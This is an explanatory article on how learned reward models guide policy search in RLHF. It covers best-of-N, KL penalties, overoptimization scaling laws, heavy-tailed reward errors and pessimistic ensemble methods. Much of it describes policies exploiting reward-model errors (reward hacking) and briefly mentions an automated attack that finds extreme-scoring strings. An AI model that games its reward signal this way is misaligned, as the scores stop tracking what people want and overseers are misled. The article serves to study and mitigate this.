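# Exploration and exploitation when a learned reward model guides the search for policies

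## Background: how a learned reward model steers a search

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of what it does. People compare pairs of outputs and say which is better. A neural network, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to give higher scores to outputs that people would tend to prefer. A search then looks for behaviour that scores well, and training reinforces what the search finds. AI companies use the method to turn raw language models into assistants, and researchers have also used it on simulated robots and video games. A reward model saves a great deal of human labour because it can score millions of outputs that no person will read. It also scores some of them wrongly, and the search has no direct way to detect these errors. Deciding how the model should guide the search is a version of an old problem in statistics,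 the trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

In 2020, OpenAI researchers trained language models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (words or fragments of words). A language model can write thousands of different summaries of a single post, far more than people can read for every post. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes the project's dataset, which has 64,832 comparisons between summaries for 123,169 posts, or roughly one comparison for every two posts. For nearly all candidate summaries, the reward model's score is the only guide to whether they deserve a closer look.

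### From comparisons to scores

A policy is a rule for behaving. For a language model, it is the set of probabilities the model assigns to possible responses y to a prompt x. Developers usually start from a model trained on a large body of text and then on examples of good responses. This model is the base policy (many papers call it the reference policy), and it generates the first candidate responses. Stiennon and colleagues also used summaries from later versions of their policy and summaries written by Reddit users.

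Judges then see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used comparisons to train simulated robots and Atari players, because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. The judgments are still noisy. In the Reddit project, the hired labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

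To turn comparisons into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a true reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a judge preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ is the logistic function. If one summary has a reward of 2 and another a reward of 1, the difference is 1, and a judge picks the first 73% of the time. A difference of 2 raises the figure to 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

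Fitting the reward model means adjusting the network to maximize the probability it assigns to the judges' choices. For each comparison, the loss is −log σ(score of the chosen response − score of the rejected one). The loss is 0.31 if the network scores the chosen response one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower. Training lowers the average loss over all M comparisons.

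Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Large differences are hard to measure. A gap of 5 means that the better response wins 99.3% of the time and a gap of 6 means 99.8%, so comparing an excellent response with a terrible one gives little information about how excellent the first one is. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that this flattening is why earlier theoretical guarantees require a number of comparisons that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. Real judges also make mistakes on easy pairs, which Christiano and colleagues allowed for by assuming that 10% of answers were random.

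### Searching with the scores

The simplest search is best-of-N, which draws N responses from the base policy, scores each with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. It needs no further training. A larger N selects more strongly for high reward, and N = 1 is the same as sampling from the base policy.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy produces a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, often one called proximal policy optimization (PPO), shifts probability towards responses that scored well. With nothing to hold it back, the policy would drift towards whatever response has the highest score. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy, and they measure the movement by KL divergence:

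KL(π ‖ π_base) = the average, over responses y drawn from π, of log[π(y|x) / π_base(y|x)]

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. A policy that makes each of its responses about 2.7 times as likely as the base policy did has moved one nat. Writing r̂ for the learned score and β for the strength of the penalty, the search looks for the policy π that maximises

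(average of r̂(x, y) over responses drawn from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_base)

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It makes the policy less likely to collapse into a single kind of response, and it keeps the outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy is the base policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled by Z(x). Suppose there are only two responses, one with a base probability of 90% and a score of 0, the other with 10% and a score of 1. With β = 1, the second response rises from 10% to 23%. With β = 0.25 it rises to 86%, and with β = 0.1 to more than 99.9%. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that under a weak penalty a small gap in scores moves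 a lot of probability, so errors that looked minor when the reward model was being fitted can become large ones in the policy. Coverage, the probability that the base policy already gives to good responses, also matters, because a good response with almost no base probability needs a very high score to become common.

Rearranging the solution shows that r̂ equals β log(π*/π_base) plus a constant for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues built direct preference optimization (DPO) on this identity. DPO fits the policy to the comparisons in one step, with no separate reward network. The policy then defines an implicit reward model, and developers who use DPO still have to decide which new responses to try and which to have judged.

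Best-of-N also moves away from the base policy. Papers long gave its KL divergence from that policy as log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 nats for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that this formula is only an upper bound. If the base policy has just two equally likely responses, the divergence can never exceed 0.69 nats, however large N gets. The formula is close for long texts, where the same response rarely appears twice. A version between the two searches draws N responses and picks one at random, with weights proportional to exp(r̂/β). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that this version's output approaches the reweighted base policy as N grows, with a KL gap that shrinks like 1/N.

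In the simplest version of RLHF, all this happens once. Judges supply their comparisons before the search starts, which is called offline feedback. With online feedback, judges also compare responses that the search produces, and developers refit the reward model as these comparisons come in. The textbook-style survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that production systems rarely stop after a single pass.

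### Exploration and exploitation

Statisticians study the general trade-off between exploration and exploitation as the multi-armed bandit problem, which can be illustrated with slot machines. Suppose a gambler has won 8 of 20 plays on one machine, a rate of 40%, and one of three plays on a second. She can exploit what she knows by playing the first machine, which has the better record, or explore by playing the second. Three plays are weak evidence, since a machine that pays out 60% of the time would still win at most once in three plays about 35% of the time. If she has two plays left, she may as well stay with the first machine. If she has a thousand, trying the second a few dozen times would lose her few wins at worst, and might reveal that it pays out 60% of the time, which would be worth nearly 200 extra wins. Failure is usually measured by regret, which is how much less she wins than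 someone who knew the best machine from the start.

The gambler sees whether each play pays, so exploiting a machine also tests it. In RLHF, nobody observes the true reward, and a learned model takes its place. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) makes this substitution explicit. OpenAI's reinforcement learning on Reddit posts ran for a million episodes, each scored by the reward model without a new human judgment. If a fixed reward model overrates some kind of summary at the start of such a run, it will still overrate that kind just as much at the end, when the policy may be writing almost nothing else.

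"Exploiting" has two meanings when a reward model guides a search. The search can exploit what the model has correctly learned about people's preferences, or it can exploit the model's errors, and the score rises in both cases. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the score still rises while the true reward falls. OpenAI's account includes an example, a summary of a post about gymnastics that begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Christiano and colleagues saw something similar in Pong when they collected comparisons only at the start of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless rallies.

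### Sampling, judging and deploying

Advice about where to search can refer to any of three decisions: which candidates to sample, which of them to send to a judge, and which response or policy to deploy. These decisions are easy to confuse because the same reward model often influences all three.

Christiano and colleagues used different rules for sampling behaviour and for choosing what people would judge. Their agent acted to maximise the predicted reward. From the resulting video clips, their system drew ten times as many pairs as people would see, then showed people the pairs on which three separately fitted reward models disagreed most. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) sampled 16 responses to each of 20,000 prompts in every round. A reward model, standing in for human judges, ranked the 16, and only the best and the worst went into the training data as a pair. They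 used a third rule to choose a policy for deployment, taking the one from whichever round did best on a validation set. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) deals only with judging, specifically with choosing which candidate responses are worth labelling.

A response with an uncertain score may be well worth showing to a judge even if it would be a poor one to give a customer. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) separates two goals on this basis. When a company learns from live users, as when ChatGPT offers someone two answers and asks which is better, the quality of every response matters, and the goal is to limit the total regret over all rounds. When the company pays annotators, a bad response costs it no more than the label, so the goal is a good final policy from as few comparisons as possible, regardless of the quality of the responses along the way.

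### Three candidates

A small invented example lets us compare proposals on the same numbers. A search has three candidates, and its estimates of their true rewards are independent normal distributions.

| Candidate | Mean | Standard deviation | Range with about a 95% chance of containing the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| B | 1.2 | 1.0 | −0.8 to 3.2 |
| C | 0.6 | 1.6 | −2.6 to 3.8 |

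The standard deviations represent epistemic uncertainty, the doubt that more feedback could remove, rather than the noise in judges' answers. An ordinary reward model gives each candidate only a single score, so a developer who wants standard deviations has to get them some other way, and they may be wrong too.

B has the highest mean, but if the means were exactly right, a judge would prefer B to A only 55% of the time. A is almost certainly decent but not outstanding. C has the lowest mean and a 35% chance of a true reward below zero, but it has a 7% chance of a true reward above 3, compared with 4% for B. Which should the search pick, and would the answer change if a judge were about to evaluate that pick?

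## Limiting the search: overfitting and the case for a fixed budget

One common approach is to search for policies that the reward model scores highly, but to limit the search. High scores carry information about what people prefer, but on this view, scores keep rising after they stop tracking those preferences. The developer therefore sets a budget, such as a maximum N in best-of-N sampling, a maximum KL divergence from the base policy or a fixed number of training steps, and stops when it is reached. Engineers similarly stop training a network early, before it starts to memorise the noise in its data.

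### Why the top score disappoints

Suppose a reward model scores three equally good summaries. Each has a true reward of zero, and each score is the true reward plus an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. Each score is unbiased on its own, but the search keeps the highest of the three, which averages 0.85. On average, then, the developer expects a reward of 0.85 and gets zero. The average top score rises to 1.54 with 10 equally good candidates, 2.51 with 100 and 3.24 with 1,000, and all of it is error. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in decision analysis, where managers rank projects by estimated value and then find that the top-ranked project falls short of its estimate.

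Real differences in quality weaken the curse but don't remove it. When the three true values lie one standard deviation apart, the option with the highest estimate is the best one 73% of the time, and its estimate exceeds its true value by 0.54 on average. When they lie two standard deviations apart, the figures are 92% and 0.21. These numbers come from a correction that Smith and Winkler (2007) issued after a reader noticed an error in their simulation. Their original figures for the overstatement, 0.22 and 0.05, were much too low.

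The standard remedy is to shrink every estimate towards the average, and to shrink unreliable estimates more. If true rewards and errors are independent and normal, a candidate whose score is s above the average has an expected true reward of

s · (variance of true rewards) / (variance of true rewards + variance of errors)

above the average. With equal variances, a score of 3 points to a true reward of 1.5. This formula also marks the limits of the curse as an argument for a budget. The expected true reward is a fixed fraction of the score, so it goes up whenever the score does. A search with errors of this kind returns less than it promises, but it never does harm, and apart from the cost of sampling there would be no reason to stop it. Shrinking all the scores by the same fraction would not even change their order. The case for a budget has to rest on errors of a worse kind.

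### The rise and fall of the true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the founding experiment at OpenAI and reported it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They wanted to measure how the true reward changes as a search goes on, but this would have taken far more human judgments than they could afford, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. With this gold reward model they labelled 100,000 pairs of responses to everyday instructions, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then searched against each small model, by best-of-N and by reinforcement learning, and scored the resulting responses with the gold model.

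The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. Simple functions of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, fit the gold score well. In the table, a and b are constants that Gao and colleagues fitted separately for each method, and the last two columns come from setting the slope of each curve to zero.

| Search | Gold score above the base policy | d at the peak | Gold score at the peak |
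|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | d · (a − b·d) | a / (2b) | a² / (4b) |
| Reinforcement learning | d · (a − b·log d) | e^(a/b − 1) | b · e^(a/b − 1) |

The constant a reflects how quickly the search improves the responses at the start, and b reflects how quickly the reward model's errors offset that improvement. For best-of-N, the curve is a parabola, so the gain falls back to zero at twice the peak's d, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak.

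Gao and colleagues placed best-of-N search on this curve using the formula KL = log N − (N − 1)/N. Going from N = 16 to N = 1,000 takes about sixty times as many samples but moves the policy only about three times as far, from 1.8 nats to 5.9. The researchers chose the parabola after seeing data up to N = 1,000, then tested it up to N = 60,000, about 10 nats. The prediction held, which is better evidence for the parabola than its fit to the earlier data.

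Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mostly to the search leaving the region where the reward model learned. Suppose longer answers were nearly always better in the training comparisons. The reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and a strong search then produces answers far longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer helps or even does harm. This kind of failure accounts for the decline, which independent noise cannot explain, for the reason given above. The optimiser's curse accounts for the gap between the two scores early in the search.

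The smooth hump in the gold score appears only in averages over many prompts. On one prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the gold score fell and then recovered as N grew. With N = 10 the search returned the right answer, a sponge, which scored 0.23 on the small reward model and 0.48 on the gold one. From N = 100 to N = 1,000 it returned a description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 and −0.34. At N = 30,000 it returned a definition of a pothole, which scored 0.95 and 0.55.

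Larger reward models reached higher peaks. More comparisons also raised the peak, but only above about 2,000, below which reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference, but using four times as many comparisons helped a lot. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters had less to gain than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

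The result most relevant to budgets concerns the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with several values of β and plotted the gold score against the KL divergence. All the runs fell on the same curve, and a stronger penalty made a run settle earlier on it, much like early stopping. At a given divergence, the penalised runs scored higher on the small reward model but showed no measurable gain in gold score. The researchers warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. If it holds, a developer who adds a KL penalty is choosing a stopping point and should not expect better responses at that point.

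A stopping point in nats also doesn't transfer between methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N, both to improve the responses and to make them worse. Best-of-N samples from the base policy and moves away from it only as fast as log N, whereas each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy the last step produced. Some of the movement in reinforcement learning is unrelated to the reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the small model's score instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning peaked somewhat higher.

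### The same hump without a separate reward model

DPO fits the policy directly to the comparisons, so it has no separate reward network for a search to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether overoptimization still occurs with DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions on the same comparisons. They trained language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven values of β for each combination of method and model size, and used GPT-4 to judge how often the results beat summaries from the dataset.

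Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fits these win rates, with half the error of a parabola in the KL divergence itself, although a parabola in d does about as well. The smallest models declined almost at once, and the largest IPO models hardly at all. Under weak penalties, many runs did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. This decline began before the network had trained on most of the examples even once, so it cannot be ordinary overfitting, which comes from training on the same examples too many times.

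Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain two judgments: one judge preferred the first response to the second, and another preferred the second to the first. The DPO loss is lowest for any policy that changes the probabilities of those two responses by the same factor relative to the base policy. One such policy splits its probability between them, but another puts nearly all of it on the third response, which no judge has seen. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of the possible responses, so training can move probability to unseen ones without raising the loss. Developers also could not use the usual training statistics to decide when to stop, because for models of a given size, the implicit reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons had no visible relation to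 the win rate.

### How far M comparisons can take a search

More comparisons raise the peak, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how the curve depends on M. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. Their model has a large stock of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of them admissible as answers. The base policy picks an admissible response without knowing anything about the rewards. Judges then make M comparisons, on pairs that somebody chose without knowing the rewards either, and a new policy uses the results to choose better. Its gain, the average true reward above that of the base policy, obeys

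gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

There are two ceilings here, one set by the KL budget K and one by the data, and the lower one applies.

The proof of the first ceiling starts from the base policy. It picks blindly, so the reward of its choice is an ordinary draw from the normal distribution, and for any positive number t the average of exp(t · (reward − mean)) is at most exp(t²σ²/2). A standard inequality then links the two policies. For any quantity f, the average of f under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the old one. With t · (reward − mean) as f, this becomes

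t · gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t gives an upper bound on the gain that holds for every t. The bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it becomes gain ≤ σ√(2K). This calculation produces the square root that Gao and colleagues observed in the early part of their curves.

The second ceiling comes from counting the responses that judges have compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are admissible for a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The new policy therefore cannot do better than the best admissible response that judges have compared. By the same argument with exponentials, the best of n normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log n) on average. Replacing n with 1 + 2pM gives the second ceiling. In effect, the comparisons support a budget of log(1 + 2pM)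 nats, and a larger budget cannot raise the limit.

A bound is informative only if some policy comes near it. Aouad and colleagues construct such a policy by choosing about √(2M) responses and having judges compare every pair, which takes at most M comparisons and ranks the whole set. The policy then picks the highest-ranked admissible response that its KL budget allows. For large budgets and datasets, its gain is within a factor of √2 of the bound. If the judgments are noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry model, only the constant changes.

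Under this law, the data ceiling rises very slowly with more data. If pM is 1,000, the ceiling is σ√(2 × 7.6), or 3.90σ. If pM is 10,000, it is σ√(2 × 9.9), or 4.45σ. Ten times as many comparisons raise the ceiling by 14%, and the next tenfold increase would add only 11%. Aouad and colleagues recommend that the budget K also grow slowly, in line with log(pM), which means about 2.3 more nats for every tenfold increase in data. For best-of-N, where the KL divergence is close to log N − 1, the same rule lets N grow in proportion to M.

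The experiment resembled Gao and colleagues' but was larger. A gold reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. The researchers trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on M of these comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each trained model, they ran best-of-N on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score at any N. A straight line in √(log M) explains 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks when the labels are noise-free, and 95% to 96% when simulated disagreement flips a third of them. For the smallest model with noise-free labels, a straight line in √M explains 80%, and one in M explains 57%. Replacing best-of-N with the exponentially reweighted base policy gave nearly the same results.

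These fits show that returns to data are roughly logarithmic, but they are weaker evidence for the square root. For the smallest model, a line in log M explains 99.0% of the variation without the square root and 99.2% with it, and the version without it fits slightly better when the labels are noisy. The two curves differ little because log M only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, although the square root does fit better for the larger reward models when the labels are clean. The fits also concern the height of the peak, whereas the rule for choosing K concerns its location and rests on the theory.

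The theory predicts that true reward levels off as the search continues, but does not fall. Its reward model scores each response by its expected true reward given the comparisons. This is a perfect version of the shrinkage described earlier, so searching further for high scores never lowers the expected true reward. Ordinary reward models do not adjust their scores in this way for responses unlike those in their training data. The law therefore describes how much true reward M comparisons can yield, and a real search that goes too far can still end up well below that.

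### When a KL limit fails

A cap on the KL divergence limits how much a policy can gain. Whether it also limits the damage from the reward model's errors depends on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as t grows. Stock returns are an example of a heavy tail, while a normal distribution has a light one.

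In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that a KL limit offers no protection against heavy-tailed error. Suppose the base policy's chance of producing a response that scores above t is 1/t³, and that the very highest scores are all mistakes. A new policy could put 1% of its probability on responses that score above 1,000 and otherwise behave like the base policy. This would raise the average score by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Putting one ten-thousandth of the probability on responses above 100,000 would raise the average by the same amount, with a KL divergence of only about 0.002 nats. With a high enough target score, the policy can raise the average by any amount while keeping the KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. The true reward barely changes, because almost all of the policy's responses are still those of the base policy.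 If the scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, putting 1% of the probability above 1,000 would require a KL divergence of around 5,000 nats.

The same paper proves that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper bound, then the true reward of the best policy grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, for heavy-tailed scores. Scores of responses written by a chat model were close to normally distributed. Scores of random token strings were more ambiguous for the larger model. They also ran an automated attack that searches for strings with extreme scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring string it found 1% of the time would move more than 13 nats from the base policy and raise its average score by less than 0.03. Heavy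 tails therefore do not seem to be the usual problem, at least in these two models, though the attack covered only a tiny fraction of the possible strings. A developer worried about heavy tails can cap the reward, but this works poorly where the true reward is also heavy-tailed, as in stock trading, because the cap would hide real gains and losses.

If the tails are light, the decline that Gao and colleagues saw needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the true reward. In their example, responses of middling quality get noisy scores and all others get exact ones. The errors are normally distributed and unbiased, yet as selection for high scores gets stronger, the true reward falls back toward the average, because the top scores go almost entirely to middling responses with large positive errors.

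Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, found a pattern of this sort in mathematics and programming, where each answer is either right or wrong. They used six recent reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. Correct answers had higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong answers were often more spread out. With a few samples the higher average decides the contest, and with many samples the wider spread does. If both sets of scores are normal, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

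N = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²) )

With means one point apart and standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.4, that happens at about N = 23. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.2 instead of 1.4, it happens at about N = 270,000. A modest change in how the reward model scores wrong answers can therefore determine whether the search goes bad almost immediately or only at an N too large to reach in practice.

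### Finding the budget without the true reward

An obvious objection is that the right budget lies where the true reward peaks, but the search has no access to the true reward. Even if every theorem above holds, a developer could know that a peak exists without knowing where it is.

The usual reply is that measuring the true reward a few times takes much less work than measuring it for every candidate. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, as N increases, the average true reward of best-of-N either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. The turn can be a peak or a valley, so a true reward that declines from the start may still recover at larger N. But a developer who sees a clear rise followed by a clear decline has found the only peak and can stop measuring.

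Their method, HedgeTune, needs a sample of responses that have both a reward-model score and a trustworthy one, perhaps from people or from a judge too expensive to use all the time. It ranks the responses by the reward model's score, works out how the true reward varies with rank, and calculates the best N from that. As an invented example, suppose the true reward equals a response's percentile in the ranking, except that the top 10% are worthless. The average true reward is then 0.41 for N = 1, which is no search, and peaks at 0.49 for N = 3. By N = 7 it is lower than with no search. If only the top 1% are worthless, the peak moves to about N = 10, so making the faulty region ten times smaller raises the best N only about threefold.

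In one test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the reward model misleading for the top 5%. Soft best-of-N, which picks among the N responses at random with weights that favour high scores, beat ordinary best-of-N by about 10% from N = 50 onwards once they had tuned its temperature. In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models on noisy labels from a larger one and again found settings that avoided the decline. Where the small model disagreed with the larger one throughout, the best setting was not to search. Developers who have preference data but no true scores can look for a good setting by trial and error on held-out comparisons.

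Yano and colleagues go further with a rule that needs no labels. As the search runs, the rule fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores and treats the one with the higher mean as the correct answers. It puts the estimates into the formula above and stops sampling once N has passed the crossover, but never before 32 samples. They report detailed results for the reward model with the most frequent declines. On problems where more sampling hurt, the rule was more accurate than standard best-of-N and used far fewer samples. It did not improve accuracy on problems where more sampling helped. The rule depends on correct answers scoring higher on average, so with a reward model that prefers wrong answers, it would mistake those for the correct ones. It is also unclear how to apply the rule to essays or advice, where quality is a matter of degree.

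A rough budget may be good enough. The parabola that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-N is flat near its top, so a search that stops at half the ideal KL divergence gets 91% of the possible gain, and one that goes to twice the ideal gets 83%. If the ideal is 2 nats, or about N = 19, any N from 6 to nearly 150 gets more than 80% of the possible gain. This tolerance depends on the parabola, and would disappear if the reward model's errors were heavy-tailed.

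The harder part of the objection is that the true reward may be measured wrongly. In nearly all of these experiments it was another reward model, GPT-4 or an answer key. Gao and colleagues note that their set-up leaves out the gap between the labels judges give and what people want. If the people or models used to calibrate a budget make the same errors as the reward model, the measured reward will keep rising after the true reward has started to fall, and the budget will be too large. A budget also applies only to the reward model, base policy and search method it was calibrated on, so retraining the reward model requires a new calibration.

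Even a well-chosen budget does not account for how uncertain each score is. Suppose the base policy makes the three candidates A, B and C equally likely, and their mean estimates are 1.0, 1.2 and 0.6. With β = 1, the KL-penalised search gives A 35% of the probability, B 42% and C 23%. With β = 0.1, it gives A 12%, B 88% and C almost nothing. Neither calculation uses the standard deviations of 0.2, 1.0 and 1.6, so B would get the same share whether its score rested on three comparisons or three thousand.

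## Pessimism: marking down candidates the model is unsure of

A pessimistic search lowers each candidate's score, and lowers it more where the reward model has less evidence. If the reward model gives two responses the same score, the search ranks the one that resembles responses judges have often compared higher. The approach comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which researchers train an agent on a fixed set of recorded experience and cannot collect more. Similarly, a search that uses a fixed reward model cannot collect new comparisons to improve the model.

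### One overrated candidate is enough

Suppose a search chooses among 1,000 responses, 50 of which are excellent. If the reward model badly underrates one of the 50, the search picks another and loses almost nothing, but if the model badly overrates a poor response, the search picks that response.

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, turned this asymmetry into a bound. Let r(x) be the true reward of an option, r̂(x) its score, x* the best option and x̂ the option with the highest score. For every option x,

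r(x*) − r(x̂) ≤ [r(x*) − r(x)] + [r(x) − r̂(x)] + (the largest value of r̂(z) − r(z) over all options z)

In the proof, the two brackets add up to r(x*) − r̂(x), which is at least r(x*) − r̂(x̂) because x̂ has the highest score. The last term is at least r̂(x̂) − r(x̂), and adding these two lower bounds gives the left-hand side. Since the bound holds for every x, underestimates do serious harm only if the reward model underrates all the good options, whereas a single large overestimate anywhere makes the bound large.

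Buckman and colleagues argue that realistic problems come close to this worst case. Bad policies far outnumber good ones, and the data cover only a small part of either group. By chance, the model scores some of the uncovered policies much too high, and those policies are probably bad because most policies are. An ordinary search is therefore safe only if the data are informative about nearly every policy, whereas a pessimistic search needs good data on just one good policy, because the penalty keeps poorly covered policies from being chosen.

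Their analysis also helps to place the KL penalty. Penalising a policy for moving away from the one that produced the data is a crude form of pessimism, in which everything unusual counts as uncertain. Even with unlimited data, Buckman and colleagues show, methods of this kind may never reach the best policy, because they go on penalising moves that the data have shown to be good. A penalty based on the uncertainty itself shrinks as evidence accumulates.

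### Three ways to combine five reward models

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) estimated uncertainty by training five reward models on the same comparisons. The models differed only in their random seeds, which changed the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the data. The hope is that the five scores will differ widely only where the comparisons leave the right score unclear.

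They tried three rules for combining the scores. In this invented example, the five models score one response 2, 2, 2, 2 and −3, and another 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0.

| Rule | First response | Second response |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Minimum | −3.0 | 0.8 |
| Mean − λ · variance, with λ = 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.9 |

The mean favours the first response, and the other two rules favour the second. The mean is not really pessimistic, because a large overestimate from one model can still rank a response first. The minimum avoids overrating a response as long as at least one of the five models does not overrate it.

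Coste and colleagues followed the experimental design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and, in the main experiments, reward models with only 44 million parameters. They also ran versions with a quarter of the labels flipped, to imitate disagreement among human judges. With best-of-N up to N = 12,500, the ensembles raised the final gold score above the average for a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and up to 75% with noisy ones. Plain averaging also improved the score, so pessimism does not explain all of the gain. With noisy labels, however, the gold score eventually fell when the mean was used to choose candidates, but not when either of the other two rules was used.

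In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced the decline, but they removed it only when combined with a small KL penalty (β = 0.01). A single reward model needed β = 0.2 to avoid the decline, and this much stronger penalty lowered the reward considerably.

With noisy labels, the variance among the five scores grew about 2.5 times during training when the policy was optimized for their mean, but only about 20% when the variance was penalized. An ordinary search therefore does seem to drift towards responses on which the models disagree. Four or five models gave most of the benefit, which persisted when each reward model was almost as large as the policy.

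### One formula for the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that all three rules follow from a single formula. For one response, let p be the distribution of rewards it might have, given what the developer knows. Imagine an opponent who can replace p with another distribution q to make the response look worse, but who pays β for every nat of KL divergence between q and p. The pessimistic score is the lowest value the opponent can reach:

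the minimum over q of { (average of r under q) + β · KL(q ‖ p) }

This is the KL-penalised search turned upside down. The search multiplies the base policy's probabilities by exp(r̂/β), whereas the opponent multiplies p by exp(−r/β), which moves probability towards low rewards. Let Z be the average of exp(−r/β) under p, so that q = p · exp(−r/β) / Z. Then log(q/p) = −r/β − log Z, and therefore

β · KL(q ‖ p) = −(average of r under q) − β · log Z

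Adding the average of r under q cancels the reward term and leaves

pessimistic score = −β · log( average of exp(−r/β) under p )

When β is very large, the penalty keeps the opponent from changing anything, and the score is the mean. As β approaches zero, the penalty vanishes and the score falls to the lowest possible reward, which for an ensemble is the minimum. If p is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average of exp(−r/β) is exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), so the score is μ − σ²/(2β), which is the third rule with λ = 1/(2β). Reversing the signs gives an optimistic score of μ + σ²/(2β).

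With β = 1, the formula changes the ranking of candidates A, B and C. The last two columns give each candidate's probability in a KL-penalised search that starts with all three equally likely.

| Candidate | Mean | Penalty, σ²/2 | Pessimistic score | Share using the mean | Share using the pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 35% | 51% |
| B | 1.2 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 42% | 39% |
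| C | 0.6 | 1.28 | −0.68 | 23% | 10% |

A now wins, and it wins for any β below 2.4. Above that, the penalty is too small to cancel B's higher mean.

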